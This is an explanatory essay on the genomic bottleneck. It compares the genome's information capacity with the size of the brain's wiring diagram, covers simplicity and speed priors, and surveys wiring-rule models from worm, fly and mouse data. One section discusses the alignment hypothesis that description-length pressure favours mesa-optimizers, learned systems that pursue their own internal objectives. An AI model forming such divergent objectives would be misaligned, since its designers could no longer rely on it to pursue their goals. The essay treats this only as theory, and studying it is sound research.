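# The genomic bottleneck: whether a small genome biases evolution towards short wiring programs

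## Genomes, description length and two kinds of prior

The genomic bottleneck is the gap between the amount of information a genome can store and the amount needed to list every connection in the brain. In humans, the list would be at least a million times larger than the genome. Yet animals are born with a good deal of working circuitry. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider hunts without being taught. Parents must therefore pass on something shorter than the list, and neuroscientists generally think it is a set of rules for building circuits.

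Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, further conclude that if everything innate has to fit in a small genome, evolution favours brains with a short description, however much computation those brains need. They add that the usual way of training artificial neural networks may not have this bias. Whether any of this follows depends on what counts as short and how much slowness matters, both of which computer scientists have defined exactly.

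### From DNA to a wiring diagram

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a sequence of four chemical letters. Almost every cell carries a copy. A synapse is a junction where one neuron, or nerve cell, passes signals to another. A wiring diagram, or connectome, lists the neurons of a nervous system and the synapses between them. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, uses "wiring" to mean both which neurons connect and how strong the connections are. This wider sense is useful here because a circuit with the right connections at the wrong strengths may not work.

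As the brain develops, young cells take on their types, migrate into place, send out axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) and form synapses with cells that the axons reach. Genes act throughout by determining which proteins a cell makes, and so which chemical signals it gives off and responds to, but nothing in the DNA resembles a map of the finished brain. How these developmental steps produce a working network is still an open question, which *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization*, a study of a small roundworm, ranks among the hardest in biology.

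Neuroscientists often describe brain development as decompression. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a plain listing of the mouse connectome would fill roughly 10 terabytes, far more than a fertilized egg holds. The paper cautions that this figure overstates the information development has to supply, because the listing could also describe an enormous number of wirings that are not realistic for a brain.

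A wiring rule is an inherited instruction that fixes many connections at once. In Zador's simplest example, each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, and this one-sentence rule can wire a grid of any size. The roundworm, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, few enough that its genome could specify every connection individually. An animal's innate circuitry consists of the connections and connection strengths that development produces without needing the individual's experience.

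Zador coined the name "genomic bottleneck", but the puzzle is older. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Zador works, scientists had failed to solve it for decades. Gary Marcus's 2004 book *The Birth of the Mind* already had the "tiny number of genes" in its subtitle. Zador added the idea that the limit might help, by pushing evolution towards generic rules that work in many situations. The term is now in common use. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), for instance, starts from it to justify a compact program that generates a neural network at each stage of growth.

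### Description length

The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given code. Writing out "01" thirty-two times takes 64 characters, while the phrase "32 repetitions of 01" takes 20. Kolmogorov complexity carries the idea to its limit. As Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines it, the complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$:

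$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $p$ is a program for it, and $l(p)$ is the program's length in bits. For a brain, $x$ would be the wiring diagram written as a string.

Most strings have no short description, and a simple count is enough to prove it. There are fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one $n$-bit string in $2^k$ can shed more than $k$ bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can shed more than ten. A wiring diagram drawn at random would almost certainly be incompressible, and no small genome could produce it to order. The innate part of a real brain has to come from the small minority of diagrams with enough regularity to compress. (What chance and experience add to an individual brain falls outside the count.)

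Nobody can measure $K$ exactly. A short program for $x$ gives an upper bound, but no general procedure can establish that a shorter one does not exist. The value also depends on the computer, although Hutter notes that switching from one universal computer to another changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) find this less reassuring in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They point out that almost any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some suitably chosen language, and that what is short depends on what the reader already has. For example, the words "Text of Hamlet" specify the whole play to someone who has memorized it. The reader of a genome is an egg cell with its own chemistry. A rule that takes a programmer one line might take an embryo thousands of DNA letters, or the other way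 round, so any claim that evolution favours short descriptions is a claim about descriptions in the language the egg cell reads.

### Length alone, or length and time

A prior is a weighting of hypotheses or programs made before the evidence comes in. The simplicity prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964. Feed a universal computer with coin flips in place of a program, and any particular program of $l$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. The weight of a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with it:

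$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-l(p)} \approx 2^{-K(x)}$$

The shortest programs dominate the sum, so the weight is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, and each additional bit of $K(x)$ halves it. Running time does not affect the weight. For example, another of Zador's sample rules is to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible. This rule takes one line to write but a vast computation to carry out, and the simplicity prior depends only on the rule's length.

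Leonid Levin's measure puts time back in. Levin complexity is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, again for the program that makes the total smallest:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

A speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it takes to run. Schmidhuber (2002) introduced the idea in *The Speed Prior*, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant based directly on Levin's measure. Their variant gives each program the weight $2^{-l(p)}/\mathrm{time}(p)$, so adding one bit of length or doubling the running time halves the weight.

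A maze shows how the two priors differ. (The numbers are invented, and real programs would be longer.) Suppose the way through takes 60 left-or-right choices, which gives $2^{60}$ possible routes. The corridors keep rejoining, so there are only about 1,800 junctions. Walls block every route except one. A program can read the map and has to print the way out. One candidate is a lookup table, which stores the 60 correct turns and prints them. Another is a crude search, which tries every route one by one. A third is a careful search, which marks each junction it visits and never explores it twice.

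| Program | Length (bits) | Running time (steps) | Length + log₂ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 80 | $2^6$ | 86 |
| Crude search | 50 | $2^{66}$ | 116 |
| Careful search | 60 | $2^{16}$ | 76 |

The crude search is 30 bits shorter than the table, so it outweighs the table under the simplicity prior by $2^{30}$, about a billion to one. The speed prior of Filan and colleagues favours the table by the same ratio, because the search is slower by a factor of $2^{60}$ and saving 30 bits offsets a slowdown of only $2^{30}$.

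But the careful search beats the table under both priors, because it saves 20 bits and is only about a thousand times slower. So a speed prior does not count against search as such. It favours the table only when the slowdown is exponential in the number of bits saved, and the result also depends on how the prior trades bits against time. Schmidhuber's original version gives a program $p$ a weight of $2^{-2l(p)}/\mathrm{time}(p)$, up to a constant factor, so an extra bit lowers the weight as much as a quadrupling of time. With that weighting, the table and the crude search tie.

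The speed prior's penalty grows with the logarithm of running time, so a trillionfold slowdown adds only 40 bits. A mouse that took a trillion times longer to notice a hawk would not survive to reproduce. If natural selection penalizes slowness, it surely does so more heavily than the speed prior, and both priors are better read as reference points than as models of evolution.

For brains, running time also depends on which program is being timed. It is the time an embryo takes to grow if the genome is the program and the wiring diagram is its output, or the time the animal takes to respond if the finished circuit is the program. A small genome limits the length of the growth program, but that alone does not make the circuit slow. For example, the four-neighbours rule is very short, and the grid it builds may respond immediately.

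### Inductive bias, base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning or selection process prefer one solution over another that fits the evidence equally well. The simplicity prior and the speed prior are both inductive biases. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that every learning algorithm needs such a bias, and that the assumptions that make it succeed in some circumstances make it fail in others.

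Evolution also needs a prior. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each carry a fixed function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs. A creature survives the day only if it returns that day's input unchanged. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor returns those three numbers correctly. But if the first generation held all possible functions in equal proportion, only one survivor in 19 will survive a fourth day with a new number, which is no better than chance. Selection produces creatures that can cope with new inputs only if the starting population was already weighted towards functions like "return the input".

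Gradient descent is the standard way to train an artificial neural network. The training program calculates how the network's error would change with each connection weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the outer process that selects a system the base optimizer. In machine learning this is usually gradient descent, and in their biological analogy it is evolution. A mesa-optimizer is a selected system that itself searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internally represented objective. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure rather than its results. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching. Humans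 qualify on this account because they plan, often for ends other than spreading their genes.

As in the maze example, a search routine can replace a long list of answers because it works out at run time what the list would have to store. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a penalty on description length favours mesa-optimizers, which run such searches, while a penalty on running time works against them.

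### The chain of claims

The argument about evolution then runs like this:

1. The genome is far too small to list the connections of a large brain.
2. Innate circuitry must therefore come from a compressed description, in the form of wiring rules.
3. Evolution therefore favours short programs over fast ones, so that its inductive bias resembles a simplicity prior more than a speed prior.
4. Gradient descent may not share this bias, because it sets the weights of a network directly, with no small genome in between.

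Hubinger and colleagues made much of this argument in June 2019, two months before Zador's paper named the bottleneck. They described DNA as an "information funnel" that puts pressure on evolution to compress the brain's structure, and noted that deep learning has no such funnel. In a 2022 essay, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov put it more bluntly, writing that evolution is "selecting for low Kolmogorov complexity because of the genomic bottleneck". Vendrov used this to explain why humans, the usual example of a mesa-optimizer, might be a poor guide to trained networks.

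The weakest step in the argument is from compression to a preference for short programs. A limit on length treats all programs below it equally, whereas a simplicity prior doubles a program's weight for every bit saved, however far below the limit the program already is. The argument therefore needs a reason why evolution would keep shortening a description that already fits, such as a fitness penalty for each bit the genome keeps. It also needs a reason to think that slow circuits don't harm an animal more than short descriptions help it.

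The contrast with gradient descent is also open to doubt. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) attributes much of the success of neural networks to their own bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, though they have no genomic bottleneck. If Wilson is right, the absence of a bottleneck does not show that gradient descent lacks a simplicity bias, so the "may not" in the last claim should stay.

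## How much the genome can hold and how much the wiring would take

The human genome is about 3 billion nucleotides long. A nucleotide is one of DNA's four letters, so it can carry at most 2 bits, and the whole sequence can carry at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Most cells hold two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little.)

For the wiring, Zador assumes $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses. Suppose the list takes the neurons in order and names the target of each synapse. Picking out one target among $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so the full list comes to

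$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 460 terabytes, roughly 620,000 times what the genome can hold. This is slightly less than the usual "million times", which comes from Zador's estimate of a shortfall of six orders of magnitude or more. Zador leaves out the strengths of the connections, arguing that synapses are noisy and may not need precise settings. Including them would raise the ratio only to about 700,000, using the figure of 5 bits for the strength of a synapse from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024).

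### How far the answer depends on the code

The size of the list depends heavily on how it is written. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025) starts with a table that has one bit for every possible pair of neurons, 1 if they connect and 0 if they don't. The table takes $10^{22}$ bits, more than a trillion times the genome's capacity, and nearly all of them are zeros. Storing only the connections that exist, with 64-bit labels for the neurons, takes $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ bits, about two million times the genome's capacity. This change of format makes the list nearly a million times smaller without using any facts about how brains are organized.

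Zador's list has some slack too. If each neuron has 1,000 targets, the list records them in some order, and the order is irrelevant. Counting only the different sets of targets gives

$$\log_2 \binom{10^{11}}{1000} \approx 28{,}000 \text{ bits per neuron}$$

or 28 bits per synapse instead of 37. The ratio drops to about 470,000, and there it stops. A code that can express every wiring of this kind needs at least that many bits for nearly all of them.

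The biological counts are less certain than the arithmetic, but on all the estimates here a list of connections would be far too large for the genome to hold. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collects published figures for the human brain ranging from 30 to 138 billion neurons, and considers 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. With the more credible values of 86 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, a record of which neurons connect takes between 0.39 and 6 petabytes, depending partly on the format. That is between half a million and eight million times the genome's capacity. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count only the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and get a gap of five to six orders of magnitude.

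### Worm, fly and human

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has more than enough room to list every connection between the worm's neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that even the wasteful table, with one bit for every pair of neurons, takes only about 90,000 bits. The genome can hold 200 million bits, enough to store the table two thousand times. The human genome is only about 30 times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has some 14 billion times as many synapses.

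The fruit fly falls in between. According to Nowinski, it has about 130,000 neurons and 32 million synapses. Its genome has roughly 180 million nucleotides. The table below applies Zador's method to all three animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | List (bits) | Genome (bits) | List ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 7,000 | $6 \times 10^4$ | $2 \times 10^8$ | 0.0003 |
| Fruit fly | 130,000 | $3.2 \times 10^7$ | $5 \times 10^8$ | $4 \times 10^8$ | 1.5 |
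| Human | $10^{11}$ | $10^{14}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ | $6 \times 10^9$ | 620,000 |

A fly's genome could almost hold the full list of its brain's connections if it encoded nothing else, so the bottleneck in this crude sense begins at about the size of an insect brain. The worm's genome has room for such a list, but the worm may not inherit one. If it builds its nervous system from compact rules instead, something other than a shortage of space must favour short descriptions.

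### The part of the genome that carries instructions

The 750 MB figure counts every nucleotide, whether or not it has a function. Biologists disagree about how many do, largely because they define function differently. The ENCODE consortium, which set out to catalogue the functional parts of the human genome, looked for biochemical activity, such as a protein binding to the DNA or a cell copying a stretch into RNA. By that standard it assigned a putative function to more than 80% of the genome. But activity alone doesn't show an effect on fitness, as *Evidence for widespread existence of functional novel and non-canonical human transcripts* concedes. Cells also produce plenty of it by accident. *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes the stricter "selected effect" definition, under which activity counts as function only if it comes with a fitness effect or signs of evolutionary constraint.

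The stricter definition of a functional site, a DNA position at which a mutation would lower fitness, suits the question here. If any of the four letters would work equally well at a position, selection has stored no information there about how to build a brain.

One way to find such sites is to compare species. Animals with harmful mutations leave fewer descendants, so functional positions change more slowly over millions of years than the rest. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports that a comparison of 240 mammals found this kind of constraint in at least 11.6% of the human genome, or 332 million nucleotides, up from an earlier estimate of 253 million. Much lower published figures mostly count constrained positions that can be identified individually, which is harder than estimating the total. The 3.5% in *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint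 to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* covers only positions that individually pass a statistical test, and the mammal study could identify only about a third of its constrained DNA that precisely. At a looser threshold, *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* finds 7.1% of positions constrained across mammals but 3.1% across primates, whose shorter history has left less time for mutations to accumulate at positions that tolerate them.

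Genetic variation among living people gives a separate check on how much of the genome is functional. Selection keeps harmful mutations rare, so a region with an unusual excess of rare variants is probably functional. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use such data in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* to infer that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the noncoding genome, the part that doesn't code for proteins. Most of these mutations are only slightly harmful. Fewer than a fifth of them fall in the 5% of noncoding positions that have changed least across mammals, which suggests that sites gain and lose their function as species diverge.

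Both methods could miss DNA that tolerates a changed letter but not an insertion or deletion. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a study of roundworms, suggests that some DNA is like this. For example, a spacer between two control sequences might work with any letters as long as it keeps its length. Such DNA would raise the functional share of the genome but add few bits, because only its length matters.

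A fair estimate is therefore that about a tenth of the genome is functional, which leaves about 75 MB. Selection has to keep every functional site intact, which limits how many a species can maintain. 75 MB is still a high estimate, since a site where two letters work equally well carries one bit rather than two.

Alexander and Yudkowsky, a blogger and an AI alignment researcher, arrive at a much smaller number in a chatroom conversation about which parts of human psychology are innate. Yudkowsky starts from 750 MB, supposes that 90% is junk, and gives a tenth of the remainder to "neural wiring algorithms":

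$$750 \text{ MB} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 7.5 \text{ MB}$$

The first tenth agrees well with the measurements. The second is a guess, which Yudkowsky introduces with "let's say", and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it. An embryo reuses the same proteins in different places and combinations. According to Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, this happens so much that one can't tie particular regulatory proteins to particular tissues. A gene that helps to wire the brain may also help to build the gut, so the wiring instructions don't occupy a separate part of the genome that one could measure.

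So 7.5 MB is a reasonable order-of-magnitude guess, and 75 MB is a safer upper limit. At 7.5 MB, the genome has one bit of wiring instructions for every 1.7 million synapses, and the gap with Zador's list grows to about 60 million-fold. Yudkowsky uses the 7.5 MB figure to argue that gradient descent on a large network would not reproduce human instincts.

### What the mismatch proves

There are at most $2^{6 \times 10^9}$ human-sized genomes, but about $2^{2.8 \times 10^{15}}$ ways to wire $10^{11}$ neurons with 1,000 targets each. These figures quantify the earlier point that small genomes cannot specify arbitrary wiring diagrams. That limit is certain for any plausible count of neurons and synapses.

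The list describes one particular adult brain, and much of the information in it never passed through the genome. So it doesn't follow that evolution has compressed the brain by a factor of 620,000, or 60 million.

If a genome's only rule were "connect to 1,000 neurons at random", the rule would fit into a few bytes, but an exact record of one resulting brain would take $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ bits. The rule isn't a compressed form of that record, because chance determines which neurons connect. A second brain grown from the same rule would share almost none of the first brain's connections.

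Real brains differ in this way too, though less drastically. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compares hemispheres from separately mapped fly brains and finds that more than half of the links between pairs of neurons, mostly weak ones, are not reproducible. The strong, highly reliable links make up only 7–16% of the total but contain 50–70% of the synapses. Chance in development may not explain all of the variation, since the flies had different experiences and the maps contain errors. But a list of every link in one fly clearly includes many details that its genome didn't determine. De Domenico expects human brains to vary in the same way because of noise in development and gene activity.

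Learning accounts for another part. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in about 10 bits per second, based on tasks such as typing and memorizing packs of cards. Someone who learned at this rate for a century without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Adding the whole genome brings the total to about 5 gigabytes. The strengths of $10^{14}$ synapses could hold about 50 terabytes. If this is right, inheritance and learning together fill about a ten-thousandth of the available capacity, and the rest is redundancy or noise.

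The estimate for learning may well be too low. It is based on tests of what people can report or act on, and experience might change synapses in ways those tests never detect. Zheng and Meister consider this possible but know of no convincing mechanism. Yudkowsky gives learning a much larger role and says the brain learns from terabytes of data. On either view, most of the detail in an adult brain isn't inherited.

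A better measure of the genome's task is how much it has to rule out. Let $N$ be the number of possible wirings and $A$ the number that would serve a newborn animal equally well. Steering development into the acceptable set takes about

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{A} \text{ bits}$$

and not $\log_2 N$. If one wiring in $2^{100{,}000{,}000}$ were good enough, 12.5 MB of instructions could suffice, however many petabytes it took to describe the result. ($N$ also includes unrealistic wirings that development probably puts out of reach, as *Cellular computation and cognition* notes for the cortex.)

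Nobody knows $A$ for a large brain, or therefore how much evolution has had to compress the innate part of the wiring. The compression may be severe, given how much a newborn colt can do. But the factor of a million isn't evidence of that, because it may come mostly from detail that evolution never had to specify.

### What the egg and the world supply

The figures so far measure only the information in DNA, not what the egg cell that reads it contributes. Mitchell and Cheney describe the proteins that a fertilized egg inherits as the decoder. The genome also doesn't need to encode the effects of physics and chemistry, such as how a protein folds or how tension shapes a membrane, just as a cake recipe doesn't need to explain what heat does to batter. The embryo keeps rebuilding the decoder as its cells divide and specialize, because they acquire new sets of proteins that read other parts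 of the same DNA.

In the language of Kolmogorov complexity, the genome's capacity limits $K(x \mid d)$, the length of the shortest program for the innate wiring $x$ when the decoder $d$ comes free. The complexity of the wiring on its own can be larger:

$$K(x) \le K(x \mid d) + K(d)$$

up to a small correction. In principle a rich enough decoder could make almost any wiring cheap to specify. The egg's proteins are an unlikely place for a large hidden store of wiring information, though, because the mother's genome directed their production. Mitchell and Cheney make the same point about the chemical marks on the DNA of egg and sperm.

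The decoder also includes a normal environment. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed to match. Normal development evidently depends on seeing edges at every angle. Zheng and Meister calculate that the stripes gave the kittens only $\log_2(180/40)$, or about 2 bits, of information by narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40.

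Relying on the environment doesn't always reduce what the genome must specify, however. Yudkowsky gives the example of an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. It needs more innate machinery than an animal that always grows a thick coat, because it must also inherit a way of sensing the cold.

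## How a few rules can wire a large brain

A list of connections has to identify every neuron separately, whereas a wiring rule identifies neurons by something they share, such as their position or the proteins on their surface, so the rule need not get longer as the number of neurons, $N$, grows. Neuroscientists have proposed rules ranging from a formula with two numbers to tables with millions of entries.

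### Distance and chemical tags

One of the simplest rules makes a connection less likely the further apart two neurons are:

$$p(d) = \alpha e^{-d/d_0}$$

Here $p(d)$ is the probability that two neurons a distance $d$ apart connect, $\alpha$ sets the overall density of connections, and $d_0$ is the distance over which the probability falls to about 37% of its value at zero distance. The rule takes two numbers, whatever the size of the brain. *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* (Salova and Kovács, 2024) fits it to detailed maps of parts of the fly, mouse and human brain. Measured in cell-body sizes, $d_0$ was 10 for the fly and mouse and 12 for the human, so nearly the same rule describes all three. *The exponential distance rule based network model predicts topology* (2024) applies the same kind of formula to connections between whole regions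 of the fly brain.

An axon from the eye needs more than distance to guide it to the right spot in the brain. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed that chemical tags guide it, a theory called chemoaffinity. The tags can be graded, with more of a protein at one end of a tissue than at the other. Two gradients at right angles give every place in a sheet of cells its own pair of levels, like map coordinates. The rule "grow to the place whose levels match yours" then connects one sheet to another point by point. The genome has to specify only the gradients and the matching proteins, so this rule doesn't lengthen with $N$ either. But axons in a bigger sheet must detect smaller differences in level. To tell 10,000 targets apart, an axon must distinguish about 100 levels along each gradient.

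Koike, Yada and colleagues write in *Sperrfy the brain* that researchers had mostly applied the theory to local sensory systems. They extend it to the whole mouse brain. PsyPost's *New computational tool decodes the molecular rules of brain connectivity* reports that they compared the activity of 763 genes in 213 brain regions with 2,213 long-range pathways. Such data need cautious reading because more than 160,000 gene measurements can match 2,213 pathways in many ways, and only some of the matches will reflect how the brain grew.

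Cell division could supply tags too. ETH Board's *Network assembly through cell division* describes a growth model of the mouse brain in which each division changes gene activity slightly, so closely related cells have similar tags and axons can use that similarity to navigate. Fourteen rounds of division turn one cell into 16,384. If each division added a 0 to one daughter's tag and a 1 to the other's, every cell would end up with a unique tag without the genome having to store a list of them.

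### Tables of cell types

Neurons come in types, which differ in their shape, their gene activity and the neurons they connect to. A table for $t$ types has $t^2$ entries, each giving the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another.

Take 10,000 neurons of 20 types, and allow 8 bits per entry. The explicit matrix has an entry for every ordered pair of neurons, while the table has one for every ordered pair of types:

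$$\text{matrix: } 8 \times 10{,}000^2 = 800{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{table: } 8 \times 20^2 = 3{,}200 \text{ bits}$$

The matrix takes 100 megabytes and the table takes 400 bytes, so the matrix is 250,000 times as large. Even if the matrix stored only a yes or no for each pair, it would be 31,250 times as large as the table. With a million neurons of the same 20 types, the table would still take 400 bytes, but the 8-bit matrix would take a terabyte.

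But the table is useless without the type of each neuron. Listing the types would take $10{,}000 \times \log_2 20$, or about 43,000 bits, 13 times the length of the table. The genome therefore gets the full saving only if development also assigns types by rules, for instance according to a cell's ancestry or position.

Like the rule of connecting to 1,000 neurons at random, the table leaves most of the detail to chance, so it specifies enough only if nearly any network of the kind it describes would work.

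How much a table saves depends on the number of types. *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* (2021) counts 118 anatomical classes among the roundworm's 302 neurons. A table for 118 types takes about 111,000 bits, more than the 91,000 bits of a yes-or-no matrix for the individual neurons, so it saves nothing in the worm. For the mouse, The Scientist's *A Neural Network Maps the Mouse Brain in Unprecedented Detail* mentions more than 5,000 types. A table for that many would fill 25 megabytes, over three times what Yudkowsky allows for human wiring instructions. Most entries would be zero, because most pairs of types never come into contact, but generating the table from something shorter would still help.

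### Repeated modules

A wiring program can be shorter if it reuses circuit designs. Similar cell types and circuits recur across cortical areas and mammal species, which suggests that development copies a standard microcircuit with variations. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a few shared blueprints describe most of the cortex's wiring.

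Their example has 10 areas with 10 cell types each, and 100 neurons of each type in each area, which again makes 10,000 neurons. A table for all 100 combinations of area and type, with 2 bits per entry to choose among four kinds of projection, takes 20,000 bits. If every pair of areas uses one of four blueprints instead, the description shrinks to

$$\underbrace{2 \times 4 \times 10^2}_{\text{the four blueprints}} + \underbrace{2 \times 10^2}_{\text{the choice for each pair of areas}} = 1{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

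The totals printed in the paper are higher than its formulas give. Enlarging an area doesn't lengthen this description. Unless a further rule fixes how the areas connect, adding areas does lengthen it, because the number of pairs of areas grows with the square of the number of areas.

Real cortex is more varied than the example. Granier and colleagues note that neurons of a single type in a single area of mouse cortex project to different, non-random sets of other areas, so an accurate table would need to divide the neurons into finer types or the cortex into smaller areas.

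### Genes that generate the table

Whether two neurons connect depends partly on whether the proteins on their surfaces fit together. *A Genetic Model of the Connectome* (Barabási and Barabási, 2020) turns this into a general model. Each neuron has a barcode that records whether each gene in a certain set is on (1) or off (0), and $\log_2 N$ genes are enough to give each of $N$ neurons a different barcode. A wiring rule depends on only some of the barcode's digits.

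Suppose eight neurons each have a different three-digit binary barcode. The rule "neurons starting with 0 connect to neurons starting with 11" has four sources and two targets, so it creates eight connections. In general, a rule that ignores $q$ digits across the two barcodes creates up to $2^q$ connections.

In matrix form the model is

$$W = XOX^T$$

where $X$ records the activity of $G$ genes in each of the $N$ neurons, $O$ records which pairs of genes promote a connection, and $W$ is the resulting wiring. Mathematicians call such a $W$ low-rank when $G$ is much smaller than $N$. Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, let all three matrices hold graded values. With 10 genes and 10,000 neurons, $X$ and $O$ together contain $NG + G^2 = 100{,}100$ numbers, in place of 100 million.

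Nearly all of those numbers are in $X$, so the description still grows in proportion to $N$. Barabási and Beynon remove this growth by making each gene's activity depend on position. Each gene is most active at one point in a sheet of neurons and less active farther away, so three numbers describe its activity: two coordinates and a width. For one sheet, the total is $G^2 + 3G$ numbers, or 130 for 10 genes, regardless of $N$.

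Shuvaev and colleagues use a small neural network, which they call a g-network, as the generator. It takes the binary labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. For 10,000 neurons, each label needs 14 digits, so the generator needs 28 inputs. With one layer of 30 internal units, it has 901 adjustable numbers. Doubling the number of neurons adds one digit to each label and 60 numbers to the generator. The generator's length therefore grows with $\log N$ if the internal layer stays the same size.

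The table below allows 8 bits for every number and assumes that development supplies the neurons' types, labels and positions.

| Description | Growth with $N$ | Bits for 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit matrix | $N^2$ | 800,000,000 |
| Gene model, 10 genes listed for each neuron | $N$ | 800,800 |
| Generator that reads labels | $\log N$ | 7,208 |
| Table of 20 cell types | constant | 3,200 |
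| Gene model, 10 genes set by position | constant | 1,040 |
| Distance rule | constant | 16 |

The shorter descriptions, like a small genome, cannot specify an arbitrary matrix. A larger brain built by a rule of fixed length has more connections but no more inherited information.

### Rules that use activity

Neural activity can refine a circuit without a longer description. A typical rule strengthens a synapse when the two neurons it connects are active together. The same short formula applies at every synapse, so its length does not depend on $N$. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of orientation columns, which can organize themselves under simple rules of this kind. These columns are groups of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at the same angle.

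The activity can arise without experience. Waves of spontaneous firing sweep across the developing retina, and Barabási and Barabási list them among the influences that pattern the visual cortex. Since the retina produces the waves itself, wiring that depends only on them still counts as innate. The description stays short in exchange for longer growth, since the rule has to act at every synapse over many rounds of activity before the circuit settles.

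### What measured connectomes show

In Salova and Kovács's maps, fewer than 2% of neuron pairs touch, so most pairs have no opportunity to connect. Touching pairs outnumber connected pairs by 4 to 1 in the fly, 12 to 1 in the mouse and 27 to 1 in the human sample, so contact alone is a poor predictor of a connection. Roundworm neurons are less selective. According to *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes*, most of them connect to about half of their neighbours, and these are largely the same neighbours in every animal.

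The distance rule also doesn't account for hubs, neurons with unusually many partners. The best-connected neuron in the mouse map had 881 partners, which is 13% of the map's neurons and about ten times what the rule predicts. Salova and Kovács matched the map much more closely by combining the total wiring length with each neuron's actual number of partners. That adds one number per neuron, so the description grows in proportion to $N$. Larger neurons can reach more partners, so a rule for size might eventually replace the list of partner counts.

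Cell type explains some of the wiring that distance does not. Granier and colleagues conclude from recent maps of mouse and human cortex that an axon's closeness to possible targets is not enough to predict its connections, and that neurons usually connect preferentially with certain cell types.

Barabási and Barabási tested their gene model on the worm. If rules connect whole groups of neurons, the wiring diagram should contain many bicliques, in which every neuron of one group connects to every neuron of another. The worm's diagram has 173 bicliques with three sources and six targets, compared with an average of 0.9 in randomly rewired networks with the same number of connections per neuron. Statistically significant bicliques include 94.6% of the worm's synapses.

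This is good evidence that the wiring has structure, but it doesn't show that rules would be shorter than a list. A list of the map's 3,503 links among 279 neurons takes about 28,000 bits. With nine-digit barcodes, a rule that marks each digit on both sides as 1, 0 or ignored takes about 28.5 bits, so rules save space only if fewer than about 1,000 are enough. The search found 9,431 bicliques, many of them overlapping, and a separate rule for each would take more than nine times as many bits as the list. A much smaller selection might cover nearly all the links, but we can't tell how small from the 94.6% figure.

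A test of one rule, with three genes marking the source neurons and three marking the targets, gives a better idea of how well such rules predict connections. The rule allows 189 connections, of which the worm has 31, compared with 8.5 expected by chance. The neurons in 153 of the unconnected pairs don't touch, so 31 of the 36 touching pairs are connected. A fairer test excludes the 16 connections from the biclique that suggested the rule, which leaves 15 connections among 20 touching pairs. That is better than the worm's usual rate of one in two, though the sample is small.

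Kovács, Barabási and Barabási (2020), in *Uncovering the genetic blueprint of the C. elegans nervous system*, use a model that takes into account which neurons touch. They study gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells made of proteins called innexins. Among 185 neurons at the front of the worm, 5,592 pairs touch and only 601 form gap junctions. The analysis identifies 19 innexin pairings that help to predict which touching neurons form junctions, including all five pairings that experiments already supported. The rules are probabilistic, since neurons with one such pairing form a junction 66% of the time. The gene data are also incomplete. About a third of the neurons have no recorded innexin, although every class of neuron forms gap junctions.

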